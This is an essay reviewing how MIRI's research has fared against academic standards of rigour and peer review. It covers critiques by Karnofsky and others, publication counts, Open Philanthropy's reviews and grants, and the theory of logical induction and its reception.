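# Has MIRI's Research Met Academic Standards of Rigor and Peer Review?

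## MIRI's publication record and its first critics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It said in its early tax filings that its mission was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In practice, much of its effort went into outreach. It held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, and it recruited through LessWrong, the website on rationality that Yudkowsky started in 2009.

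In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit, and in January 2013 it took its present name. That April Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, announced that it would do less outreach and turn to what he called Friendly AI math. This grew into the agent foundations programme, which works on the basic theory of how an idealized agent should reason and decide. One problem is how a program could trust a successor that reasons by the same rules, which Löb's theorem, a classical result in logic, seems to prevent. Another is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Work of this kind produces theorems and arguments but no working system to test, so people have to judge its quality by reading it.

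### Five questions, and what peer review can answer

Judging this research means asking whether its results are correct, new, and hard enough that a specialist would not have found them quickly. It also means asking whether they passed peer review (assessment by independent experts before a journal or conference accepts a paper), whether other researchers have used them, and whether they help make AI safe. A theorem can be correct but trivial, or deep but useless for safety. A refereed paper can also be wrong. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* appeared in a conference volume in 2012. Five years later, according to MIRI's *Revisions* page, the institute attached a warning that the original findings rested on a dataset error.

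Passing review also means different things in different fields. Mathematicians publish mainly in journals, where one or two referees read the argument closely, often over many months. Most post a preprint (a public version that has not been reviewed) long before the journal decides. Computer scientists publish mainly in refereed conference proceedings, for which a committee collects several reviews of each submission by a fixed deadline. A paper at a leading conference counts as much as a journal article, though a reviewer with a few weeks and many papers to read may not check a long proof in an appendix. Workshops attached to those conferences have lower standards for acceptance, partly because they are meant for presenting unfinished work. Philosophy journals usually hide the author's name from the referees and reject most submissions. Their referees judge whether an argument is original,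 careful and informed about earlier work, and they may recommend a paper whose conclusion they disagree with.

### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

The first influential outside assessment came from Holden Karnofsky (2012), who then helped to lead the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, he explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. One of his main objections was that the institute had ignored "tool AI", software that works out and displays options without acting on them. He thought this would be safer than the goal-pursuing agents the institute planned for. The rest of the critique concerned the organization itself, and three of its complaints bear on research.

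His first complaint was about output. Publications per person seemed low to him, and the core staff seemed to spend more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training than on theory. He also found the endorsements unimpressive for an institute that made such enormous claims. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no record of either agreeing with the institute's specific views, and he suspected from their talks that they disagreed. His third and most serious complaint was that the institute had passed up chances to test itself by aiming for accomplishments that an outsider could recognize, such as a commercially viable invention. He wrote that its stated goals were either basic housekeeping or as vague as "publish more papers".

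Muehlhauser conceded much of this. After reading a draft, he told Karnofsky that the objections were either correct, especially about past organizational competence, or incorrect but never answered in clear writing. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that when he became director and called the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote in the same thread that he had lacked the ability to run the organization and had known it. In a longer reply, Muehlhauser granted that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and had not tried very hard to get them, but he pointed out that the 2009 edition of the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, discussed Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky. He argued that commercial products would distract from the mission and that thirty-year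 forecasts can't be tested quickly. He said that producing the missing theory would take a research team with a few million dollars a year and a supply of able mathematicians, and that building a movement was the way to get both.

Karnofsky answered that the more broadly an organization defines its mission, the more impressive it has to be in general, because donors have fewer concrete products to check. That seems fair as advice to donors, but it is limited as a judgment of research. He did not claim to have found an error in a theorem, and in 2012 there were few theorems to examine. MIRI's own publication list has 31 entries dated 2012 or earlier, and all but a few are forecasts, work on ethics, or arguments about risk.

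### The dispute over citations in 2014

Two years later the argument moved to publications proper. Scott Alexander (2014), a psychiatrist and blogger who had once done odd jobs for MIRI, collected it in *Tumblr on MIRI*. The critic, who wrote under the name su3su2u1 and claimed a PhD in physics and a job in machine learning, had called MIRI "primarily a fanfic and blog-post producing organization". Pressed for something more substantial, the critic went through MIRI's website and counted 6 peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in the institute's whole existence. Most physics students, the critic wrote, publish that many on their own by the end of a doctorate, in about half the time. (MIRI's present list has 9 journal articles and 15 conference papers dated 2014 or earlier. The count was somewhat low, then, but not misleadingly so.)

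The critic gave more weight to citations than to the number of papers. Alexander had offered the attention of Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others as proof that MIRI's outreach worked. The critic replied that the purpose of outreach was to get AI researchers to work on MIRI's ideas, and that citations are a direct measure of who is doing so. By that measure, almost nobody was except MIRI itself and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which cited each other. The critic's own best-cited physics paper had, by the critic's account, more citations than all of MIRI's peer-reviewed journal papers together. MIRI also did not seem to be trying to change this. The critic thought its papers on Löb's theorem were interesting and probably right, but they were only available as drafts on MIRI's own website.

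Alexander and his allies, one of them a MIRI employee, had four answers:

- MIRI had turned to mathematics only in April 2013, so there had been little time to publish any.
- Its earlier work on AI strategy belonged to no established field. No journal existed for it, and the few people who studied such questions naturally cited one another, as did the three or four teams in Alexander's own corner of psychiatry.
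- It was short of staff. MIRI wanted a full-time science writer to turn results into papers, and Yudkowsky was slow at formal writing.
- Academics who chase publications spend their time on formatting, resubmission and editors' tastes, and an institute with private donors could skip all that and get on with the problem.

The critic did not accept the first answer, having heard the institute describe Friendly AI research as its primary purpose in talks well before 2013. The founding mission supports the critic, but MIRI's publication list supports the defenders' claim that something changed. Of its 22 entries for 2013, 11 concern logic or decision theory, a sharp break with earlier years. All 11 are drafts, notes, working papers or technical reports that MIRI did not submit for peer review.

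The second answer is good, but it fits the strategy papers much better than the mathematics. Citation counts depend on how many people work in a field, so a low count may mean that the work is bad or that few people work in the field. Logic, however, already has journals, and Alexander himself agreed that mathematical results should be submitted to mathematicians.

Some commenters on Alexander's post accepted the premise of the fourth answer but still objected to it. Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference, agreed that counting papers is silly, because it rewards authors for splitting their work into many small papers. But he pointed out that problems often surface while a proof is being written up, so until that is done there is only "a potentially promising idea". A research mathematician who posted as Jadagul thought formal publication was important but not critical, and a full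 write-up very important, because a surprising number of "proofs disintegrate between the proof sketch and the finished document". MIRI held that it was necessary to prove theorems because nobody's intuition about safe AI could be trusted. Jadagul argued that people who believe this should meet a higher standard of write-up than anyone else.

The critic wanted to know whether anyone was using MIRI's results, which is the fourth of the five questions. The mathematicians' complaint falls under the first, because nobody, including the authors, could yet be sure that an unfinished draft was right.

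*Definability of "Truth" in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues, proposed a way around Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define its own truth. The mathematician John Baez had called it potentially interesting, and both sides in the dispute cited it. The MIRI employee reported that Christiano was actively working on a publishable version. MIRI still listed the paper as a draft in June 2026.

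### The record by type of venue

In June 2026, that list contained 118 papers. The table below counts each paper once, under the most formal venue MIRI gives for it.

| Venue | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Journals | 13 | *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* (2019), *The Journal of Philosophy* (2020) |
| Conferences | 25 | Interactive Theorem Proving (2015), Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (2016), NeurIPS (2018) |
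| Workshops | 7 | AI and ethics workshops at the AAAI conference (2015, 2016) |
| Book chapters | 9 | *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) |
| Preprints, technical reports, working papers and drafts | 64 | *Logical Induction* (2016), *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) |

The list therefore gives no refereed venue for more than half the record, including the two papers for which MIRI is best known, although a shorter paper on the subject of each did appear in one. Ten of the 13 journal articles deal with forecasting, policy, ethics or general questions of AI risk. Only three belong to the mathematical and decision-theoretic programme, and MIRI still lists one of those as forthcoming. Of the 25 conference papers, eight went to a small series devoted to artificial general intelligence, and ten more to meetings on computing and philosophy or on the future of AI, all before 2013. The remaining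 seven appeared from 2015 to 2018 at established conferences on AI, AI ethics, logic and theorem proving. So in the four years after the dispute, MIRI did begin to publish where its critics had asked it to.

Much of this better-placed work had authors from outside MIRI. At Interactive Theorem Proving in 2015, MIRI's Benya Fallenstein presented a paper, written with Ramana Kumar, then at Cambridge, on how a proof assistant can reason about its own logic. Two papers appeared at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2016. Jan Leike of the Australian National University led the first, with Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor of MIRI, on how players in a game can learn to predict one another when each is also modelling the rest. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote the second, on agents that do not learn to resist interruption. Armstrong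 was a MIRI research associate but not an employee. He also wrote the 2018 NeurIPS paper with Sören Mindermann, who was not a MIRI employee either. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the *Journal of Philosophy* article, was written by Nate Soares of MIRI and the academic philosopher Benjamin Levinstein.

MIRI's own researchers wrote two of the papers. Scott Garrabrant and four MIRI colleagues presented a short account of their work on logical uncertainty at Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge in 2017. Andrew Critch was the sole author of the article in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which extends Löb's theorem to reasoners with limited resources. At least one paper from the line of work that su3su2u1 had found interesting but unreviewed therefore passed a journal's peer review. Critch's article, like the philosophy article, appeared in print three years after its preprint.

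Some of MIRI's papers have outside co-authors, so the institute's own output is smaller than the totals suggest. But the collaborations also show that some academics thought the problems MIRI studies were worth their time. That is weak evidence that the work is useful, though better evidence than an endorsement from a physicist.

In a later online debate, one participant said that computer scientists in Norway, among others, seemed to publish about 0.5 to 1 paper per person per year, and that MIRI's peer-reviewed technical output was roughly the same. This is weak evidence. The participant called the comparison very broad and did not explain who counted as a computer scientist, how to divide a paper with several authors, or which of MIRI's people to include. The last choice greatly affects the result. MIRI's list has 21 journal and conference papers from 2013 to 2020, or about 2.6 a year.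 That is below 0.2 per person for the fourteen researchers and associates whom Alexander counted in 2014, but about 0.5 for five full-time researchers. Norwegian academics also teach, which MIRI's staff did not, and a count of papers gives a minor workshop-style conference the same weight as NeurIPS.

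## Open Philanthropy's reviews and grants, 2016 and 2017

Before 2016, most outsiders judged MIRI by how it was run or how many papers it published. That year Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that grew out of GiveWell, asked specialists to read some of the papers. The foundation, whose executive director was Karnofsky, was deciding whether to give MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers.

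MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. All were in highly reliable agent design, MIRI's search for complete, principled descriptions of reasoning and decision-making. One concerned programs that reason about programs like themselves. The other four concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but take too much computation to work out, such as a distant digit of pi. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that leaned towards work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano might have helped to write, since he was now one of its technical advisers.

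The other advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the four advisers read each written paper, and the foundation also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The outside reviewers judged the argument, its novelty and its significance for the theory of reasoning. They also estimated how long a graduate student or a specialist would need to get comparable results, which journal referees are seldom asked to do. Only the advisers were asked whether the work would reduce the risks of AI. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, an early form of logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the foundation's program officer for AI risk, heard it presented and reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The process ended with a day-long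 meeting of the advisers and the foundation's staff.

### The verdict and the first grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risks compared with other research it might fund. The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one exception and one split verdict. After talking to its advisers, the foundation compared all the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, which they thought was substantially less than a supervised student would do. The advisers also agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

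The foundation called its judgment of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative". Some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if done well. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

The comparison with a graduate student annoyed some of MIRI's supporters. One donor, who knew the doctoral students in mathematics at Oxford, thought that only some of the most talented would produce as much. The donor added that MIRI deserved credit for putting vague problems into technical form, after which the solutions might not be hard. Steinhardt replied that the reviewers had cared about this too, and the published reviews confirm it. He quoted passages in which they asked whether MIRI's definitions fitted the problems that had motivated them.

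Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It wrote that it could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and that it chose the one that best signalled its attitude. Its reasons for the grant had little to do with the quality of MIRI's papers. It thought it might be wrong about the research, since few people were clearly qualified to judge it. MIRI had also written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did, had brought new people into the field, and had begun a second research programme closer to machine learning. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year, but after two years it would probably want a stronger case for the research, good results from the machine-learning programme, or some other new achievement.

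### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the reviews of the three papers that were already public. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, answered the reviews point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did best and was the only one of the five results that had already passed peer review. HOL is a formal logic used in proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. A program that will install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe therefore cannot show that proofs in its own logic are trustworthy. Fallenstein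 and Kumar addressed this problem by assuming that a number of inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sets so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove their existence, and each one allows one more level of trust. If *n* of them are enough to prove a statement inside a model of the logic, then the statement is actually true provided that *n* + 1 exist. Fallenstein and Kumar also wrote software that proves such theorems automatically.

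The outside reviewer knew of no earlier general-purpose system that could support an arbitrarily deep tower of such reasoning. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, though one of them could probably finish the implementation in well under a year. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on a self-updating program, and apparently had not yet built the proof checker that such a program would need.

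Both advisers who reviewed the paper doubted that it mattered for safety. One called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but still rated it less promising than usual, because they expected advanced AI to rely on heuristics rather than proofs. Soares replied that MIRI did not intend to build AI out of theorem provers and used logic because it was the best available tool for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". He also argued that a heuristic probably won't work well if it approximates a method that would not work. He added that MIRI had chosen this paper mainly for Kumar's work on the theorem prover. The paper that received the strongest praise for technical skill therefore owed much to an academic collaborator.

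"Inductive Coherence", by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, is about assigning probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic. No program can compute probabilities for all of them that fully obey the ordinary rules of probability, so Garrabrant and colleagues looked for estimates that come to obey the rules as the program runs longer. They added a stricter condition for sequences of sentences where each implies the next, and proved that an algorithm can meet it.

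One outside reviewer thought the paper was clearly written and the theorems seemed correct, but could not see why this condition was the right one. The algorithm takes double-exponential time, and anyone who stops it early probably can't tell how far the estimate is from its final value. The same reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and called the authors "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but advised taking this with a huge grain of salt. The other outside reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and asked for natural examples in which the algorithm did better than older ones. An adviser praised the writing but objected that the guarantee was more about a system's eventual power than its safety. A program could satisfy the definition and still assign certainty to things it had not proved, as long as more computing time would correct this.

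Soares accepted that the lack of examples was a weakness. He was less troubled by the doubly exponential running time. Existing theories of ideal reasoning are uncomputable, so he saw a computable algorithm as progress.

"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, received the harshest reviews. It is about forecasting a series of outcomes when each arrives late and the delays can grow without limit, as when predicting the results of longer and longer computations. The three showed that no method can always keep up with the best forecaster in a given pool, but they gave an algorithm that approaches the predictions of an optimal forecaster if the pool contains one.

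One outside reviewer wrote that the proofs did not establish the results. The reviewer found several gaps in Lemma 7, on which the main theorem depends. One step used a probability bound that holds only for a number fixed in advance, but applied it to a number that depended on chance. Another assumed without proof that certain quantities form a Markov chain, in which each term depends only on the one before. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort, and estimated that a postdoc or junior professor with the right knowledge could replicate the results in a couple of weeks but would need a month or two to write a correct argument.

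The other outside reviewer was also unconvinced that every argument was rigorous, and thought that any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The two reviewers' estimates are too far apart for either to deserve much weight, but both reviewers thought the main idea was simple. Soares later said that MIRI had finished the proof in less than a week, which is consistent with the criticisms that it was easy and that it was careless.

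In his published reply, Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor had posted clarifications, and MIRI had updated the preprint. The reply covers the Markov chain but does not mention the misapplied bound, for which the reviewer had already suggested a fix. On another point, Soares's argument was stronger than the reviewer's. The reviewer had asked why MIRI did not use a standard method that weights each forecaster by past success. Soares answered that this method fails on the paper's own example, in which one toss of a fair coin decides a whole run of outcomes that are revealed together after a delay. After a long run of heads, the method favors whichever forecaster always predicts heads, although the next run is just as likely to be tails.

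His main defence was that the two weaker papers mattered as a pair. "Inductive Coherence" gives a way to respect logical relations between statements, for example by never giving two contradictory claims probabilities that add up to more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence" gives a way to respect observed patterns, so that someone who has seen many digits of pi will think a distant digit is as likely to be 5 as 3. He had little interest in either algorithm in itself. MIRI was surprised that the simplest ways of achieving these two aims were incompatible, and trying to combine them led to logical induction. This is a good reason to expect more from the research than either paper suggests. But it does not excuse the gaps in Lemma 7, and a reviewer who received only one of the papers could hardly have guessed the connection.

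### Forecasts, and the argument that good ideas look simple

Before the reviews began, Soares sent the foundation his probabilities that the outside reviewers would find each paper bad, "meh" or good.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Outside reviewers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Lukewarm |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Unfavourable, with gaps in the proof |
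| "Optimal Predictors" (an unpublished draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Reviews not published; very mixed overall |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% | 65% | 10% | Very favourable |

He was right about the general mood. He expected reviewers of "Inductive Coherence" to say much what the reviewers for IJCAI, a leading AI conference, had said: that the mathematics was correct but perhaps not hard, and that its purpose was unclear. He also foresaw complaints that "Asymptotic Convergence" ignored the usual simplifications of its field. But he had written that serious technical flaws would surprise him, and he gave the HOL paper only a 10% chance of the response it got. (It had a single outside reviewer, and forecasts of 10% should come true now and then.)

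We learn little from his correct prediction of a cool reception, because MIRI expected one whether or not it had made real progress. His wrong predictions are more useful, because they suggest that outsiders could follow the mathematics well enough to find a mistake the authors had missed, and could recognize good work on an unusual problem. Both are evidence against the idea that the reviewers simply lacked the background.

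Yudkowsky had offered a deeper reason to distrust them. In an email that MIRI shared with the foundation beforehand, and that Soares later published, he argued that the techniques that eventually make AI safe will probably have very simple cores. Each might take three paragraphs to explain, and any reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He thought a difficult proof from MIRI would be a sign that it was still flailing. His example was Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for making an AI indifferent to whether people switch it off, which he said failed completely but helped anyone who saw it fail understand the problem better.

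He is right that difficulty is a poor measure of value, and the core idea of causal models, which he also mentioned, is simple. But trivial ideas look simple too. If reviewers can't tell valuable simple ideas from trivial ones, another test is needed, such as whether other people find the idea useful. His argument also has no bearing on whether a proof is correct.

MIRI's more concrete complaint was that the sample left out a paper it had offered, its solution to the "grain of truth" problem in game theory, written with Jan Leike and published at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2016. A MIRI employee described it as the only paper in the batch written with academic publication in mind, and Soares had estimated at least a 40% chance that outsiders would rate it "good". The foundation excluded it because it did not meet other selection criteria, perhaps because it built on earlier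 work with Christiano. Since a stronger paper was available, the comparison with a graduate student is less reliable as a judgment of MIRI as a whole. MIRI shares the blame for the omission, since one critic asked why it had not sent its best papers by academic standards, and Soares attributed the problem to an honest miscommunication.

### Dewey's estimate

Open Philanthropy had promised to explain its view of the research in more detail. Dewey did so in a 2017 essay, speaking for himself and warning that colleagues, advisers and MIRI staff disagreed with parts of it.

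He began with the best case he could make for highly reliable agent design. He argued that advanced AI will have a huge impact, and that past some point people may be unable to intervene. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. So they need to understand what they are doing, and basic science of this kind has an outstanding record in other fields. Soares, in reply, wanted to restate the step about minor mistakes. He meant that some choices look small early on but make a system very hard to align later, much as a decision about text strings in the C language in the early 1970s still causes security holes. He did not think the code had to be free of bugs.

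Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, but he doubted that better ones would help. The nearest precedents for such theories are Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction, and AIXI, an idealized agent built on it. He had found no case of anyone using a theory of this kind to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He also thought that a promising programme would have won more advocates among AI researchers by then. MIRI's unusual style and distance from academia might explain some of this lack of support, but he argued that they could not explain all of it, because the reviewers had described the papers accurately and some had found the HOL paper impressive.

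Because of these two doubts, he saw about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI if they had little other alignment research to draw on. But he thought other research already under way, on training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, was more promising, and if it worked, agent design would have little to add. This lowered his estimate to about 10%, the figure he thought should guide funding. Thoughtful people at MIRI were much more optimistic, and he thought there was more than a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was. Given his own 10% estimate, and because few other funders were likely to step in, he was glad to support some of the work. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for it.

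A commenter objected that the rival approach, which was largely Christiano's, might look better only because far fewer people had tried to criticize it. Christiano answered that his approach was also more concrete, and so easier to criticize. The same commenter noticed that all four advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. This is a fair concern about the panel, though Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach before moving away from it. Dewey's numbers are best read as a summary of his judgment, since he did not calculate them, but they do show that he doubted the research and still wanted to fund it.

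### The second grant

Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom the foundation did not name. It wrote that the researcher was interested in AI safety and that at least one of its close advisers, and the machine-learning community generally, considered the researcher outstanding. It had not previously found anyone with similar credentials and enthusiasm for MIRI's work. By then it had also made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement.

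The foundation remained sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. It claimed only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, and that the case for this was now much more robust. It added that it would not normally make such a grant on the basis of one review. Even so, one of MIRI's critics, who had bet $1,000 at even odds that the next evaluation would be no more favourable, conceded, and the winner had the money sent to MIRI.

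A philosopher of science who posted online as Dunja found the decision disturbing. The grant was more than twice the size of a European Research Council starting grant, one of the most prestigious awards for younger researchers in Europe, and it was based on one person's opinion of a paper that no journal had published. When Dunja wrote to ask about its criteria, the foundation replied that it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning and did not have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name. Dunja argued that a second or third expert could have caught a bias or a blind spot, and that the foundation could also have invited competing proposals, set milestones, or divided the money between groups.

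Some of the replies were good. One commenter pointed to MIRI's refereed conference papers, and Dunja corrected a claim that it had published none since 2015. One defender noted that the short announcement built on the long one of 2016, and that the yearly amount had risen by a factor of two and a half, not seven. They also argued that AI alignment was pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers had not yet agreed on problems, methods or standards. A panel of machine-learning experts could judge ordinary machine learning, but nobody was an established expert on alignment. An open call might only have encouraged existing groups to relabel their existing work. A funder who hopes for a few great successes also has to make some bets that look foolish to others.

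Dunja answered that a new field still needs standards. When Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, the evidence was too weak to accept the theory, but other scientists could already see that it was worth pursuing and how to pursue it. MIRI's work drew on decision theory and machine learning, and both fields have plenty of experts who could check its methods in the same way.

This seems right for the mathematics, and the foundation's 2016 review is the best evidence for it. Outsiders had found gaps in a proof, MIRI had responded, and anyone could read both sides. In 2017, the missing report mattered much more than the missing name, since referees are usually anonymous. Without the report, nobody outside the foundation could tell whether the reviewer had checked the proofs, admired the idea, or thought that it would make AI safer.

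## How academics received logical induction and functional decision theory

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, was written mainly for logicians and computer scientists. It presented a theory that the unnamed reviewer behind Open Philanthropy's second grant had praised. A year later, Yudkowsky and Soares released a paper on decision theory, whose natural readers were philosophers, and it got a much worse reception.

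### Prices for mathematical statements

Someone who hasn't worked out the 87,653rd digit of pi should presumably give a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7, but ordinary probability theory does not allow this. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a truth of arithmetic, and in logic every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950.

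Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The reasoner posts new prices every day and has to buy and sell at them, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day *n* in polynomial time (for example, *n*² steps but not 2ⁿ).

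"Logical Induction" values a trader's holdings on a given day under every way of labelling statements true or false that is consistent, by propositional logic, with what the prover has listed by then. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit form a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears, then makes a guaranteed profit of 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. If the prover has shown that at least one of two statements holds, and their prices are 20 and 30 cents, then ten shares of each cost $5 and must be worth at least $10.

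Similarly, suppose the price of "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7" keeps returning to 15 cents as *n* grows. A trader who sells at that price pays out $1 about one time in ten, so makes an average of 5 cents a share. (The trader has to keep the number of unsettled bets small to limit the risk.) If no efficient method predicts the digits better than chance, the price must therefore approach 10 cents. The criterion permits a single bad price, which costs the reasoner only a limited amount, but rules out errors that keep recurring in a pattern some trader can find quickly.

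### What the theorems do and do not establish

The main theorem is that a program can compute such prices. On day n, the algorithm pools a growing list of traders, gives each a limited budget, and searches for prices at which the pool could gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. The pool's total gain therefore stays below $1. Suitable prices always exist because a trader's orders must change continuously with the price, without a sudden switch from buying to selling. This rule also handles a classic paradox. If a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, its price converges to 50 cents.

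Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the price of every statement converges, since otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit the prices are coherent, meaning they obey the ordinary rules of probability. More surprisingly, if a fast program can write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, even if the prover won't reach its proof until long afterwards. The single criterion thus achieves both aims that MIRI had pursued separately in "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence", two of the papers that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found unimpressive.

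The logical induction criterion does not guarantee a sensible price on any particular day. If the first million days of prices were replaced with nonsense, the sequence would still satisfy the criterion. No computable function can give, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. A program could use such a function to decide which statements are provable, which logicians have known since the 1930s to be impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use", and compared them to Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run but which resembles some useful methods.

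### The reception of logical induction

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the logical induction preprint, passed peer review at Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), a conference for computer scientists, logicians, economists and philosophers. It is 15 pages long and omits the proofs for lack of space, leaving them to the preprint, which runs to well over 100 pages. Its acceptance is good evidence that specialists found the idea new and interesting, but weaker evidence that anyone checked the mathematics. But the construction takes up less than ten pages of the preprint, and the proofs of convergence and coherence take about two pages each, so a logician can check the central claims without relying on the referees.

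The acknowledgements in *Logical Induction* thank Scott Aaronson, a well-known complexity theorist outside MIRI, for comments, but that does not mean he endorsed the result. Later work that builds on the idea is better evidence. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), which also appeared at TARK, is one example. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, both then at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote it with Abram Demski, who was then at MIRI.

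Oesterheld and colleagues wanted to know how a reasoner with limited computing power should choose between options, as well as what it should believe. Suppose one option pays 1 if a certain binary digit of pi is 1 and pays 0 otherwise, another always pays 0.6, and the digit is too distant for the agent to calculate. Under standard decision theory, the agent should simply calculate the digit. Oesterheld and colleagues instead describe an agent that faces a long series of such choices and uses a set of hypotheses, each of which specifies an option and predicts its reward. The agent must not overestimate its own rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if the total shortfall between predicted and actual rewards keeps growing. If the digits are unpredictable, the agent learns to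 take the certain 0.6. They prove that a computable agent can meet this standard, using an auction in which hypotheses bid for control and lose wealth when their predictions are too high.

Oesterheld and colleagues credit logical induction as part of their inspiration, but they do not use its theorems. They explain that the obvious approach, maximizing expected utility according to a logical inductor's probabilities, fails because an agent also needs to judge what would happen if it took options it won't take. Garrabrant had pointed this out in 2017. Making the agent act at random would avoid this problem, but neither he nor Oesterheld and colleagues thought a theory of rationality should require that. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues had expected that logical inductors could "already serve as a drop-in replacement" for the perfectly logical reasoners of game theory and economics, an expectation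 that was too optimistic for reasoners that have to act on their beliefs.

Andrew Critch, one of logical induction's five creators, described another gap in the theory in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), written with a co-author. The theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, and no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do. Both of these later works had an author with ties to MIRI, so they show that the idea remained in use but are weak evidence of how far it spread.

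### Functional decision theory and the bomb

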